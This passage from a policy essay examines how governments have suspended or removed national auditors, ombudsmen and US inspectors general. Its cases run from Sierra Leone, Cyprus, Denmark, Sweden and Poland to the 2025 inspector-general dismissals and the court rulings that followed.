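Lara Taylor-Pearce had been Sierra Leone's auditor general for ten years when President Julius Maada Bio's government suspended her and a deputy in November 2021. Her office was about to submit its annual report, which included findings on spending by the president's office. The government alleged professional misconduct, including a breach of confidentiality.

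The constitution gives the auditor general much the same protection as a senior judge. A tribunal must examine the case, and parliament must approve removal by a two-thirds majority. The government set up a tribunal, but its members took office only in 2022, months after the suspension. They found against Taylor-Pearce in 2024, and parliament voted that December to remove her.

The government could therefore say that it had followed the procedure, and the tribunal upheld allegations against her. But she had lost control of the office on the first day, as Atkinson did, and somebody else ran it for the three years before parliament voted. Protection against removal is much weaker if the executive can suspend the auditor during the process. A strict time limit on suspension, or a rule that only a court can order one, would have made more difference than requiring a larger majority in parliament.

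### Cyprus: dismissal by a court

Odysseas Michaelides, auditor-general of Cyprus from 2014, was popular and combative. He investigated the country's sale of passports to rich foreigners and often criticised officials in public. His longest quarrel was with the attorney-general, George Savvides, over access to files, the limits of the auditor's powers and decisions about prosecutions.

In 2024 Savvides asked the Supreme Constitutional Court to dismiss Michaelides for inappropriate conduct. Savvides argued that this conduct included public attacks on the motives of the attorney-general and the deputy attorney-general, and a refusal to respect legal advice. Michaelides and his supporters saw the case as an attempt to punish an auditor who had embarrassed powerful people. The court unanimously ordered his dismissal in September 2024, and the president appointed a successor. Michaelides accepted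 that he had to leave office, and founded a political party the following year.

This case is harder to judge than the other two. Judges heard the arguments and gave reasons, and the executive did not force Michaelides out while they were deciding. An auditor who accuses other officials of bad faith without enough evidence harms his own institution. But the attorney-general, who brought the case, was also a main target of the criticism, and a future auditor may well conclude that it is safer not to criticise the holder of that office. A reprimand, if the law had allowed one, would have dealt with the complaint about Michaelides's language and left him in his post.

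All three countries had a single auditor general, so removing one person changed the leadership of the whole office. These cases illustrate the risk of having a single head, but they were chosen because they ended badly, so they can't show that boards do better.

### What outside auditors can do to help

The INTOSAI Development Initiative (IDI) runs the SAI Independence Rapid Advocacy Mechanism for auditors who face an immediate threat. IDI staff gather information from the audit institution and others, and compare the facts with the Mexico principles. They can then write to the government or parliament, publish an assessment or a statement of concern, and alert donors and other auditors. IDI opened 18 cases between 2018 and 2025 and issued four reports and seven statements of concern on them.

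IDI used the mechanism in Ghana and Sierra Leone, and neither auditor got the job back. It cannot give governments orders. Its influence depends on whether the government cares about its reputation or needs money from donors who care about auditing, and on whether a local court, parliament or newspaper takes up the argument. The mechanism probably works best against a draft law or a planned budget cut, because a government can drop either quietly, while a president who has already forced an auditor out would have to admit a mistake in public.

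Eighteen cases in eight years is also very few, given that 44 per cent of institutions report interference in their budgets. Many auditors may prefer to negotiate privately with a finance minister, because an international complaint could make their next budget worse.

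## Ombudsmen: oversight that starts from complaints

A national auditor chooses what to examine, but an ombudsman mostly waits for complaints about matters such as pensions, prison rules and unanswered letters. The first ombudsman, however, was a prosecutor who worked for an absent king.

### From the king's prosecutor to parliament's

By 1713 Charles XII of Sweden had been abroad for almost thirteen years, mostly at war, and his administration at home had fallen into disarray. According to the Parliamentary Ombudsmen's *The Office was established in 1809*, he created a Supreme Ombudsman to check that judges and officials obeyed the law and to prosecute those who did not. An *ombud* in Swedish is a representative, such as a lawyer acting for a client. The Supreme Ombudsman represented the king against his own officials, much as a Chinese censor did.

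The Riksdag, the Swedish parliament, took over the office for part of the eighteenth century, until the monarchy recovered its power. In 1809, after a coup, a new constitution divided power between the king and the Riksdag. The king kept the old office, by then called the Chancellor of Justice, and the Riksdag gained its own ombudsman, the *Justitieombudsman* or JO.

The new ombudsman's duties closely resembled the old one's, but the king could no longer choose the person who prosecuted his officials. The constitution also gave the ombudsman an indirect hold over the king. The king was immune from prosecution, but a senior official had to countersign each of his decisions, and the ombudsman could prosecute an official who countersigned an unconstitutional one. No Ming censor had a comparable power. Axberger (2009), who was himself one of the Swedish ombudsmen, admits in *The Original Recipe*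 that his predecessors never used this power very vigorously. The first of them, Lars Augustin Mannerheim, preferred diplomacy.

This part of the work faded as Sweden became democratic and parliament gained direct control of the government. Ministers are outside the ombudsmen's authority, and a committee of the Riksdag examines them instead.

The ombudsmen's other powers remain unusually strong. The constitution, reproduced in the Parliamentary Ombudsmen's *Instrument of Government*, lets them read the records of courts and authorities, and requires officials to answer their questions and public prosecutors to help them on request. They supervise judges as well as civil servants, and may sit in on a court's private deliberations.

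Most of Sweden's nineteenth-century ombudsmen prosecuted officials keenly. Over time, they began to publish criticism of officials who admitted a minor fault instead of prosecuting them. They prosecuted those who disputed the fault, so that a court could decide. In the 1970s the Riksdag greatly narrowed the criminal liability of officials, and prosecution became rare. Meanwhile, complaints became the office's main source of work. It received about 8,000 complaints in its first century and now receives roughly 10,000 a year.

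### Why the Danish version travelled

Depression, war and reconstruction had left Danish ministries with wide powers over trade and daily life. Suing them was slow and expensive, the courts would not review how officials used their discretion, and Denmark had no separate administrative courts. The 1953 constitution provided for an ombudsman, and Stephan Hurwitz, a professor of criminal law, took office in April 1955.

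Gammeltoft-Hansen (2009), then Denmark's ombudsman, describes in *The Introduction and Development of the Swedish Justitieombudsman in Denmark* how the Danish office departed from the Swedish one. The Danish ombudsman oversaw ministers, because Danish ministers run their departments, but not judges. The offices also differed in practice. The Danish statute let the ombudsman order a prosecution or disciplinary proceedings, but by 2009 no ombudsman had ever done so. Danish officials usually act in the name of a minister or an authority, so it made more sense to criticise the authority than to punish an individual official. Hurwitz relied instead on a modest clause that let him state his views to the person concerned.

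The Danish version of the office was much easier to copy than the Swedish one, which needed a tradition of holding officials personally liable and judges who would accept supervision by parliament's representative. The Danish version needed little more than a parliament that could agree on a respected person and ministries that would answer that person's letters.

Hurwitz also worked hard to promote the ombudsman idea, lecturing abroad and giving an interview on the BBC. In 1959 he wrote a paper for a United Nations seminar on administrative abuses, held in Kandy, Ceylon. New Zealand's attorney-general attended the seminar, and in 1962 New Zealand became the first Commonwealth country to appoint an ombudsman. Britain followed in 1967 but required citizens to send their complaints through a member of parliament, a rule that still applies to complaints about government departments.

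Poland's communist government created the office of ombudsman in 1987 as a concession to the opposition, and probably expected it to be a façade. The first ombudsman, Ewa Łętowska, made it a real defender of citizens' rights.

In 2019 the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, counted ombudsmen in more than 140 states. Ombuds Blog's *International Ombudsman Institute Adopts Ethical Principles Guide* (2026) gives a figure of more than 200 offices in 100 countries, but this covers only members of the ombudsmen's international association.

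### What happens to a complaint

In *The Ombudsman in Denmark*, the American law professor Gellhorn (1966) examined in detail how the early Danish office handled complaints, drawing on its records and on interviews with officials, lawyers and prison staff.

Anyone could complain free of charge. Complainants had to give their names, write within a year of the event, and first use any appeal available inside the administration. Hurwitz saw each letter himself before one of his seven lawyers took it on.

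The office screened out most cases. In 1964 it registered 1,370 and dismissed 1,200. Of the dismissed cases, 394 were outside the ombudsman's jurisdiction and 240 came from people who could still appeal. Others were late, trivial or requests for information. The office often needed only a telephone call to learn that the authority had already done what the complainant wanted.

If the case was not rejected, the lawyer asked the authority for its files or, more often, for a written explanation. The complainant could comment on the explanation, and the authority could then reply. Ministries were unsure whether they had to hand over internal working papers until parliament settled the question in 1996, though Gammeltoft-Hansen notes that before then they had generally supplied what the ombudsman wanted.

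The finding came in a letter to the complainant, with copies to the officials involved. One importer claimed he had paid too much customs duty on seven lots of nylon. Hurwitz rejected the complaint about five lots, but thought the customs department had been too quick to refuse a refund on the other two, and asked it to reconsider. The department agreed. Hurwitz did not say how much the importer should get.

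If an authority refused a recommendation, Hurwitz could take the matter to parliament, in his annual report or separately, but he almost never asked parliament to back him. Other ombudsmen publish special reports on a single subject. In April 2026, for example, the ombudsman of New South Wales told the state parliament that audits of COVID grants had treated some recipients unfairly, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *IOI Ombudsman News 16/2026* (2026).

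Between 1960 and 1964 the Danish office registered 5,745 cases and investigated 856 of them, or 15 per cent. About a quarter of the investigations, or fewer than one in twenty registered cases, led to criticism or a suggestion for the future. Hurwitz opened only about sixty cases on his own initiative, usually after newspapers reported a scandal. But he also used some complaints to look into wider problems. After one taxpayer complained about delay, he studied the whole tax administration, and Danish lawyers credited him with speeding it up.

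### How often governments comply

Danish authorities are free to disregard the ombudsman's criticism but "almost always" take note of it, according to the Danish Parliament's *Institutions of the Parliament*. England's ombudsman for local government and social care, which received about 18,000 complaints and enquiries in 2023–24, regularly reports that councils carry out more than 99 per cent of its recommendations. The European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about European Union institutions, has reported acceptance rates of around 80 per cent.

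These numbers don't measure influence very well, because an ombudsman can reach a high rate by asking only for what officials will accept. An observer told Gellhorn that Hurwitz "does not often give advice unless he believes it will likely be taken". Many of his recommendations recorded settlements he had already negotiated. The English ombudsman also usually agrees the remedy with the council before issuing a decision, so one would expect a rate near 100 per cent.

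An authority can also comply in one case without changing its general practice. Hurwitz told the Danish police they had no right to keep the fingerprints of a man they had cleared. They destroyed his but continued to keep everyone else's. Seven years later, a senior officer told Gellhorn that the matter was "still under study".

Payments to complainants are harder to fake. The International Ombudsman Institute (2026) reported in November that the ombudsman of Punjab, Pakistan, had secured 216 million rupees in overdue payments for 269 people within three months. That averages about 800,000 rupees each, though the total doesn't show how many others complained and got nothing.

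British governments usually accept their ombudsman's findings too, but they have refused in one of the largest cases the office has handled. In March 2024 the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman found that the pensions department had taken too long to write to women born in the 1950s about the rise in their pension age. The ombudsman recommended paying each affected woman between £1,000 and £2,950. Expecting the department to refuse, it took the unusual step of asking parliament to arrange the payments.

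The government apologised for the delay in December 2024 but refused to pay compensation. It argued that most of the women had known the pension age was rising, and that a compensation scheme could cost up to 10.5 billion pounds. In November 2025 it agreed to reconsider because an old research report had surfaced. It refused again in January 2026.

A government should be able to weigh a cost of that size against other uses of the money, and an unelected official should probably not make the final decision. But the department was judging a claim against itself. Parliament was supposed to solve that problem, but the government had a large majority there.

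### The Venice Principles

The Venice Commission's *Principles on the Protection and Promotion of the Ombudsman Institution* (2019) do for ombudsmen roughly what the Lima and Mexico declarations do for auditors. They are more specific than the Lima Declaration about how an ombudsman should enter and leave office:

- **Appointment.** Parliament should preferably elect the ombudsman by more than a simple majority, after a public call for candidates.
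- **Term.** The term should be longer than that of the body that makes the appointment. A single term of at least seven years is best.
- **Removal.** The law should list the grounds, which may cover only incapacity and misconduct. Removal should need at least as large a majority as election did, and preferably a larger one.
- **Funding.** The budget should be adequate, and nobody should cut it during the year unless other state institutions face the same cut. Auditors may check whether the ombudsman's spending was legal, but not second-guess the office's priorities.

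An ombudsman should also have an enforceable right to see all relevant documents, including confidential ones, and to demand a reply from officials within a reasonable time. Under the principles, officials must respond to a recommendation but may reject it.

Denmark's successful office would fail part of this test. The Danish parliament confirms or replaces the ombudsman after every general election and, as Gammeltoft-Hansen explains, can dismiss him at any time without giving reasons. France departs from the principles in another way. Its new Defender of Rights took office in July 2026 for a six-year term on the president's proposal, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *IOI Ombudsman News 29/2026* (2026).

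The Danish exception suggests that strict rules matter less where politicians have long left the ombudsman alone. But many European ombudsmen cannot count on being left alone. Before the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly endorsed the principles, one of its committees published a report expressing concern that ombudsmen had faced threats in many member states (PACE 2019).

### Adam Bodnar's extra ten months

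Poland's parliament elected Adam Bodnar as ombudsman, formally the Commissioner for Human Rights, in 2015. The Law and Justice party (PiS) won power soon afterwards, and Bodnar became a prominent critic of its changes to the courts. Public television, which was close to the government, sued him personally in 2019.

Bodnar's five-year term ended on 9 September 2020. A new commissioner needed the approval of both houses of parliament. PiS controlled the lower house, the Sejm, but the opposition had a narrow majority in the Senate, and the two houses could not agree. Bodnar stayed in office under a 1987 statute that kept the old commissioner in place until a new one took over.

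Six days after the term expired, a group of PiS deputies asked the Constitutional Tribunal to strike down the statute. Wróblewski (2020), who worked in Bodnar's office, sets out both sides in *The Ombudsman before the Polish Constitutional Tribunal*. The deputies argued that the constitution fixed the term at five years and that an ordinary statute could not lengthen it. They said a commissioner who stayed longer would be acting without authority, and citizens who relied on him might find his actions invalid.

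Bodnar replied that the rule kept the office working and independent of the government. He argued that parliament had a duty to choose a successor in time, and that citizens should not lose their commissioner because it had failed to do so. The heads of Poland's central bank and national audit office stayed on under similar rules, as did ombudsmen in Sweden, Denmark, Spain and more than a dozen other countries.

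The Constitutional Tribunal ruled unanimously for the deputies on 15 April 2021. It reasoned in *The Polish Ombudsman's fulfilment of duties* (2021) that nobody may exceed a term of office, and that people who ask the commissioner for help need to know that he has the power to give it. It delayed the ruling's effect for three months so that parliament could pass a new law.

The argument from the constitution's text is respectable, but the argument about protecting citizens is much weaker, because a commissioner whose authority might be questioned serves citizens better than an empty office. Verfassungsblog's *Bad Tandem* (2021) found it perplexing that the Tribunal rejected a temporary extension for Bodnar but seemed ready to let parliament appoint a temporary replacement, which would have let PiS bypass the Senate. Ziółkowski, in *The term of the Ombudsman and the constitutional principle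 of trust*, objected that judges whom parliament had elected unconstitutionally took part in the decision.

PiS did not get its own candidate. Bodnar left on 15 July 2021, and six days later the Senate voted 93 to none to approve Marcin Wiącek, a law professor with support from both sides. PAP's *New obudsman appointment ends protracted political battle* reported that this was the sixth attempt to fill the post. The ruling may have helped bring about the compromise, because the opposition had little reason to accept anyone else while Bodnar could stay, and both sides faced an empty office once he had to go.

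But PiS compromised mainly because it lacked a majority in the Senate. When Wiącek's term ended in July 2026, a coalition opposed to PiS controlled both houses. It chose Sylwia Gregorczyk-Abram, a lawyer who had campaigned against the PiS court reforms. In *Rzecznicy w tajemnicy*, Siedlecka (2026) complained that the parties had picked their candidates without involving the public, though the Sejm later held a public hearing. The Senate approved her by 59 votes to 25, and PiS senators asked whether people on their side could trust her, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Jest nowy Rzecznik Praw Obywatelskich. Senat się zgodził na wybór Sejmu* (2026).

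She may well prove fair to everyone. But requiring both houses to approve the appointment led rival parties to agree on a candidate only while each controlled one house. The larger majority that the Venice Principles recommend would have forced the coalition to negotiate in the Sejm.

### Do weak powers protect the office?

South Africa's Public Protector can impose binding remedies, but many other ombudsmen argue that they get more done because they cannot give orders. Officials may be more frank with someone who cannot punish them.

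Denmark offers some support for this. Civil servants fought the creation of the office and won the right to be investigated by their own agency rather than by the ombudsman. By the mid-1960s none had used that right, and many had complained to the ombudsman about their own superiors. The president of a large civil service union told Gellhorn that civil servants had been wrong to be scared. Weak powers also helped Hurwitz gain a wider remit. When local councils resisted his supervision, he answered that someone who could only make recommendations could hardly threaten their autonomy. Parliament extended his authority to many local matters from 1962, though not as far as he wanted.

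Sweden makes the argument less convincing. Its ombudsmen have kept the power to prosecute for more than two centuries, and Axberger calls the respect for their decisions almost surprising. Bodnar could not order the government to do anything, but his power to criticise it and take part in court cases was enough to make PiS want him gone. Hurwitz was safe partly because he avoided fights he would probably lose. A teachers' union told Gellhorn that it found him too close to the ministries.

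Officials found it easy to ignore the ombudsman. The Ministry of Justice resisted his repeated requests to explain its decisions to the people affected, and brusquely rejected his advice to let people involved in traffic accidents see the police reports. He could have asked parliament to intervene, but he wanted to keep the ministries' cooperation.

His successors had more success with one of these requests. In the early 1970s the ombudsman began a campaign for authorities to give reasons to anyone who asked for them. Denmark's first Public Administration Act, passed in 1985, went further and required authorities to give reasons along with the decision. Persuasion had worked, but the law came thirty years after Hurwitz took office, too late for the people who had complained to him.

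## Dismissing a watchdog: the United States inspectors general

American presidents have long had wide freedom to dismiss inspectors general, as the Danish parliament has with its ombudsman, but for most of four decades they rarely used it. In January 2025, Donald Trump removed most of the inspectors general of the big departments in one evening.

### The 1978 Act

Congress passed the Inspector General Act four years after the Watergate scandal drove President Richard Nixon from office. The Act covered twelve departments and agencies at first, and Congress later added dozens more. The president nominates the inspectors general of the larger agencies and the Senate confirms them. The president is supposed to choose them without regard to party, for their "integrity and demonstrated ability" in fields such as accounting, law and investigation. In most smaller agencies, the head or board chooses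 the inspector general.

An inspector general works under the agency head's general supervision, but the head may not stop an audit or investigation. The Act makes exceptions for a few departments, including Defense and Justice, whose heads can halt an inquiry to protect such things as military plans or a criminal case but must then explain the decision to Congress.

Twice a year the inspector general writes a report for the agency head, who has thirty days to send it to Congress. The head can add comments but cannot change the text. For reports of "particularly serious or flagrant" problems, the deadline is seven days. The reports therefore reach Congress through the head of the agency being watched, and the Atkinson case showed that an official in that position may decide not to forward something.

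The Justice Department's lawyers objected to the bill in 1977. They thought an official in the executive branch could not properly answer to Congress too, and that a duty to explain removals interfered with a power that belonged to the president alone. Congress kept both requirements. Under the original Act, the president could remove an inspector general at any time and only had to tell both houses why.

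### From Reagan's clean sweep to thirty days' notice

Ronald Reagan dismissed all fifteen inspectors general then working, confirmed and acting, on the day he took office in January 1981 (Goldsmith, 2025). He said he needed people in whom he had full confidence. Members of both parties protested, and he later reappointed about a third of the fifteen.

Reagan had broken no law by dismissing the inspectors general, but the protest led him to bring some of them back. It also seems to have had a lasting effect. In 1989 George H. W. Bush's administration asked inspectors general to offer their resignations, then dropped the idea when they and members of Congress objected.

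In 2007 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have given inspectors general seven-year terms and allowed removal only for listed causes such as neglect of duty. George W. Bush's administration threatened a veto. The law that Congress passed in 2008 dropped the fixed terms and the list of causes, and instead required the president to send both houses written reasons thirty days before a removal. Barack Obama's removal of Gerald Walpin a year later showed that a president could meet this requirement while giving very little explanation.

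### The 2020 dismissals and the 2022 law

Trump removed Atkinson in April 2020, and six weeks later he removed Steve Linick, the State Department's inspector general. Linick's office had been looking into whether Secretary of State Mike Pompeo used staff for personal errands, and into arms sales to Saudi Arabia that Pompeo had approved. Pompeo had asked Trump to dismiss Linick but denied that this was retaliation. Trump again told Congress only that he had lost confidence. He put one of Pompeo's officials, the head of the department's Office of Foreign Missions, in charge of Linick's office.

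The Washington Times (2025) linked these two dismissals to the law that Congress passed in December 2022. The law kept the thirty-day notice period but required the president to supply a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons". It also restricted the use of leave during that period, after Atkinson had spent his last month in office on leave. To place an inspector general on leave during the thirty days, the president must now determine that the person's presence at work poses a threat, and tell Congress.

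The law also limited who can fill a vacancy. Normally the departing inspector general's senior deputy takes over. The president may choose someone else, but only another Senate-confirmed inspector general or a senior official in an inspector general's office who worked there for more than 90 days of the previous year. This rule would have barred Trump from giving Linick's job to one of Pompeo's officials.

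A president can still remove a bad inspector general. In 2024, after an inquiry found that the Railroad Retirement Board's inspector general had mistreated staff, Joe Biden gave Congress notice and removed him.

### The emails of 24 January 2025

On the first Friday of Trump's second term, the White House personnel office sent inspectors general identical two-sentence emails. "Due to changing priorities", their positions were "terminated, effective immediately", according to a letter from House Oversight Democrats (2025). Agency heads then cut off the inspectors general from computers, networks and buildings.

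Published counts of the dismissals differ. Three days after them, Goldsmith wrote "at least 17". AP settled on 17, and the House Democrats wrote of "more than a dozen". The White House issued no list, so the early numbers came from what the dismissed inspectors general told colleagues and reporters. Higher totals usually include people Trump dismissed later. *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) put the figure at nearly 20 by June 2026.

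AP found that only two inspectors general of cabinet departments had kept their jobs. Trump had appointed several of the dismissed officials in his first term, so a wish to remove Biden's appointees can't fully explain the dismissals. Hannibal Ware, who led the Small Business Administration's office and chaired the inspectors general's council, wrote back that the emails were not "legally sufficient". Trump told reporters the next day that such dismissals were "a very common thing to do". He said he didn't know the people involved, but that "some people thought" some had been unfair or had not done the job.

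Paul Martin, the inspector general of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), kept his job in the first round of dismissals. The administration had frozen most foreign aid and was sending the agency's staff home. On 10 February, Martin's office reported that these measures had left USAID largely unable to monitor $8.2 billion of unspent humanitarian aid. The White House dismissed him by email the next day and gave no reason.

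It is hard to think of a better explanation for Martin's dismissal than his report, though the timing doesn't prove the connection. His case may also have discouraged reporting more than the larger purge did. In the model of a watchdog deciding whether to report, the decision depends on how much a report adds to the risk of dismissal. The January emails went to nearly everyone, whatever they had written, so staying silent would not have protected them. Inspectors general who were still in office in February had reason to think that a critical report could get them dismissed within a day.

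### Storch v. Hegseth

Eight of the inspectors general dismissed in January sued on 12 February 2025. The case is named after Robert Storch, who had been inspector general at the Defense Department. The eight offices covered departments that together spend more than $5 trillion a year. The plaintiffs asked the court to declare the dismissals void, confirm that they still held their posts, and order the government to stop obstructing them.

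The government's lawyers answered that the law did not require the president to wait thirty days after notifying Congress, according to Law360's *Storch et al v. Hegseth et al* (2025). Even on that reading, the emails broke the rule, because Trump had not notified Congress beforehand. The government's more serious defence was that the rule was unconstitutional.

In her 24 September ruling, Judge Ana Reyes considered it "obvious" that Trump had violated the Inspector General Act, according to Law&Crime's *Federal judge says it's 'obvious' Trump broke the law*. But she refused to reinstate the eight inspectors general because they had not shown irreparable harm.

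A court normally orders the government to undo an action only if the harm couldn't be repaired later, for example with money. Reyes reasoned that the Act entitled the inspectors general to thirty more days in office. If she reinstated them, Trump could send Congress a proper notice, wait thirty days, and lawfully dismiss them all again. They had therefore lost at most a month's work, which she did not consider irreparable harm. She reached this conclusion "even assuming" that the Act was constitutional, a question she left for later.

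The reasoning correctly describes what the plaintiffs could lose, but it makes weak removal protections harder to enforce in court, because their holders lose less when a president ignores them. Reyes also assumed that Trump would send the notice promptly. Writing "detailed and case-specific reasons" for eight people he said he didn't know would have taken some effort, though probably not much, because the Act doesn't call for a judge to decide whether the reasons are good.

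Reyes was weighing the harm to the plaintiffs, so the calculation also left out Congress. Congress receives notice so that members can question a removal before it happens. Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer and 28 other Democratic senators had filed a brief supporting reinstatement, but they were not plaintiffs.

The judge wrote that the inspectors general had "deserved better from their government", and left open whether they could claim back pay. She then paused the case until the Supreme Court decided a larger dispute about the president's power to dismiss officials.

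The case restarted after that decision. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Storch v. Hegseth* shows that both sides reported back on 13 July 2026. A week later Reyes set a timetable for August towards summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. Eighteen months after the emails, no court had granted the eight any relief.

### What the Supreme Court decided in June 2026

The larger dispute concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and Congress had allowed the president to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump dismissed one commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, in March 2025 because her service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities.

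On 29 June 2026, six Supreme Court justices held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this protection was unconstitutional. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, that officials who use it act on the president's behalf, and that voters can hold the president responsible for them only if the president can dismiss them at will. The majority overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected FTC commissioners.

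The majority did not decide what this means for inspectors general. One open question is whether they exercise executive power at all. Roberts wrote that an agency does so when it carries out a law "against private parties", such as by making rules or bringing lawsuits. Inspectors general mostly examine the government itself, and most of them cannot fine anyone or write regulations. Roberts cited a passage from *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) as an example of how an office might lack executive power. In that passage, the Court treated gathering and reporting information as work that Congress could give to one of its own committees.

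That is a fair description of most of what an inspector general does. But inspectors general also subpoena contractors, and many employ criminal investigators who carry guns and make arrests. The health department's inspector general can fine private parties and issue regulations. Roberts added that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work but may not "foist" them upon the president. Under that rule, Congress can keep an office like the GAO independent because it belongs to the legislative branch, but it may well not be able to do the same for an inspector general inside a president's department.

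Another open question is whether the Court's new rule reaches "inferior officers", meaning officials who work under someone below the president. The Court did not explicitly say, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) pointed out. Goldsmith thinks inspectors general are inferior officers because agency heads supervise them. The Court held in 1886, in a case about a naval cadet engineer named Perkins, that Congress can restrict the removal of inferior officers when it lets department heads appoint them.

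That precedent held in its first test in July 2026, when a federal judge in Virginia, Michael Nachmanoff, ruled for Mary Comans, a former finance chief at the federal disaster agency, and rejected the government's claim that the president could dismiss her at will. Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth (2026), in *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter*, argued that he was right, because a president who controls an official's superior already controls how the official uses power. They expected the question to reach the Supreme Court soon.

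The Perkins rule helps inspectors general in smaller agencies whose heads appoint them, but it does not obviously cover those in the big departments, because the president appoints them. The inspectors general of the big departments were the main targets in 2025.

### The exception for the central bank

The Court decided *Trump v. Cook* on the same day. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, after another official accused her of mortgage fraud. By law, governors serve fourteen-year terms, and the president can remove them only "for cause". The justices voted five to four to let Cook stay in office while her lawsuit continued.

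Arnold & Porter's *The End of For-Cause Removal?* (2026) explains the reasoning. The majority upheld the governors' protection because the Federal Reserve follows a tradition going back to the first national banks. It also held that courts can review whether a president really has cause, and can keep a wrongly dismissed official in place. Cook was entitled to notice of the charge and a chance to answer it, but Trump gave her no meaningful chance to answer. He can still try to dismiss her again using a proper procedure.

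Inspectors general can't easily use the historical argument, because Congress created their modern office in the 1970s. Trump moved to dismiss both Cook and Storch without the notice that the law required, but the courts kept only Cook in office. She was entitled to keep her post until 2038 unless the president could show cause, so notice and a hearing might save it, whereas Storch was entitled to only thirty more days in his. If Congress gave inspectors general protection like Cook's, and the courts upheld it, judges would have both the power and a good reason to reinstate them.

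### The case against restricting removal

Goldsmith published his analysis three days after the dismissals. He concluded that Trump had defied the 2022 law but had probably acted lawfully, because its notice rule is probably unconstitutional.

Goldsmith regarded the rule as a weak version of removal for cause, because a president who must supply a "substantive rationale" cannot dismiss an inspector general for no reason. In one respect it is stricter than the usual version, which lets a president with cause act immediately. Before *Slaughter*, the Court had recognised an exception to the president's removal power for inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking role. Goldsmith doubted that inspectors general qualified. They serve indefinitely, can investigate almost anything in their agency, choose their own investigations, and set policy for audits and investigations. In some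 ways that makes them more powerful than the independent counsel, a special prosecutor whose protection the Court upheld in 1988.

Eric Soskin of the Transportation Department, one of the inspectors general dismissed in January, agreed with the government. The *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin* (2025) describes removal at will as "the overwhelming default rule".

The legal argument for letting the president remove inspectors general rests on a democratic one. An inspector general can damage careers and tie up a department for years, and voters can do nothing about it. If the president can't remove an investigator who is biased or bad at the job, nobody is responsible for the investigator's mistakes.

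Goldsmith thought the limits on replacements had a much stronger legal basis. The power to remove officials comes with the power to appoint them, but the Constitution's appointments clause doesn't cover temporary stand-ins. A president may name stand-ins because of the duty to see that the laws are carried out, which includes keeping the government running. Once Congress has made a rule about vacancies, the president has to follow it, a view the Justice Department had accepted for more than a century. The Constitution also lets presidents fill posts temporarily while the Senate is in recess, and that power would be almost pointless if they could install anyone they liked at any time.

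He noted one risk to this argument. In 2024 the Court had put some of the president's dealings with the Justice Department beyond Congress's control, partly because of the same duty to carry out the laws. He doubted the justices meant to go further. These views explain why he had supported the 2022 rules on vacancies but considered reform of removal "hopeless".

### The case for fixed terms and removal only for cause

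The rival proposal, which is close to the House's 2007 bill, would give inspectors general a fixed term, usually seven years, and let the president remove them early only for reasons such as incapacity, neglect of duty or misconduct. In 2021 the House passed another bill restricting removal to listed causes, but the Senate preferred the notice rule that became law in 2022.

Supporters of allowing removal only for cause argue that an inspector whom the president can dismiss for any reason has much the same incentive to keep quiet about failures as the officials under inspection. In their view, a for-cause rule still lets a president remove inspectors who are lazy, abusive or dishonest, and rules out only dismissal for reporting something true and unwelcome.

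They can also argue that it takes little from the president. An FTC commissioner can impose a policy the president opposes, but an inspector general can usually only recommend. A president who disagrees with a report can ignore it, rebut it or order the agency to do the opposite. The president still controls policy, and voters can still judge it, though they may judge it better if they know what the inspector general found. Congress also has an interest, since it can't sensibly fund or amend a programme without reliable information about how it works.

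Fixed terms would partly address the complaint that inspectors general are unaccountable. Inspectors general currently have no guaranteed time in office and no end date, even if they perform badly. With staggered seven-year terms, every president would fill some posts routinely and could bring in new people without a purge. There would also need to be a rule for when a term ends before the Senate has confirmed a successor. Without one, fixed terms would produce the sort of vacancy that disabled Taiwan's Control Yuan.

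This is the better argument on the merits, mainly because an inspector general who stays too long can do less harm than a regulator who does. But *Slaughter* has made Goldsmith's view look even stronger as a forecast of what the current Supreme Court would accept. The Court would probably strike down a for-cause removal rule for presidentially appointed inspectors general, unless the justices decided that investigating and reporting is not executive power.

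Limits on removing these inspectors general would be more likely to survive under the Perkins rule if Congress let department heads appoint them, but each department head would then choose the department's own watchdog. The Constitution also allows Congress to have courts appoint inferior officers, as they once appointed independent counsels. That would avoid the conflict of interest, but judges might be reluctant to take on dozens of appointments, and the Supreme Court could still end the protection by narrowing Perkins.

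The debate has picked up since the ruling. Newhouse (2026) reported in *Inspectors general are facing an identity crisis* that in September former leaders of the inspectors general's council proposed changes to it. In *The identity crisis threatening federal watchdogs*, Lerner (2026) described inspectors general as caught between the executive's priorities and their statutory independence.

### What a notice rule can do

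A notice rule leaves the decision to dismiss an inspector general with the president but is meant to deter bad dismissals. It gives Congress a month to hold hearings, reporters a stated reason to check, and the inspector general time to finish reports and secure evidence.

This works on presidents who care about the political consequences. George H. W. Bush backed down in 1989, when the law required no advance notice. Presidents dismissed very few inspectors general between Reagan's purge and the 2008 law, so most of the restraint must have come from the reaction they expected in Congress.

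That reaction was feeble in 2025. Charles Grassley, a Republican senator and long-standing defender of inspectors general, said there "may be good reason the IGs were fired" and asked Trump to explain. Rand Paul, whose committee oversees inspectors general, thought many of them needed replacing but said there might be a process to follow. Goldsmith called this "weak stuff" and argued that only Congress, acting through politics, could protect inspectors general from a determined president.

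If Trump had obeyed the rule, the inspectors general he fired in January could still have been gone by the end of February. But during those weeks the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, moved into the departments and sought access to their records and payment systems. Inspectors general who still had their passes and staff could have watched this happen, and Martin could have kept reporting on USAID until the middle of March. Thirty days' notice can be valuable to a watchdog, which also gives a president a reason not to give it.

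The government has so far paid little for ignoring the legal requirements for dismissing inspectors general. If the courts eventually limit compensation to the notice period, it will owe each plaintiff about a month's salary.

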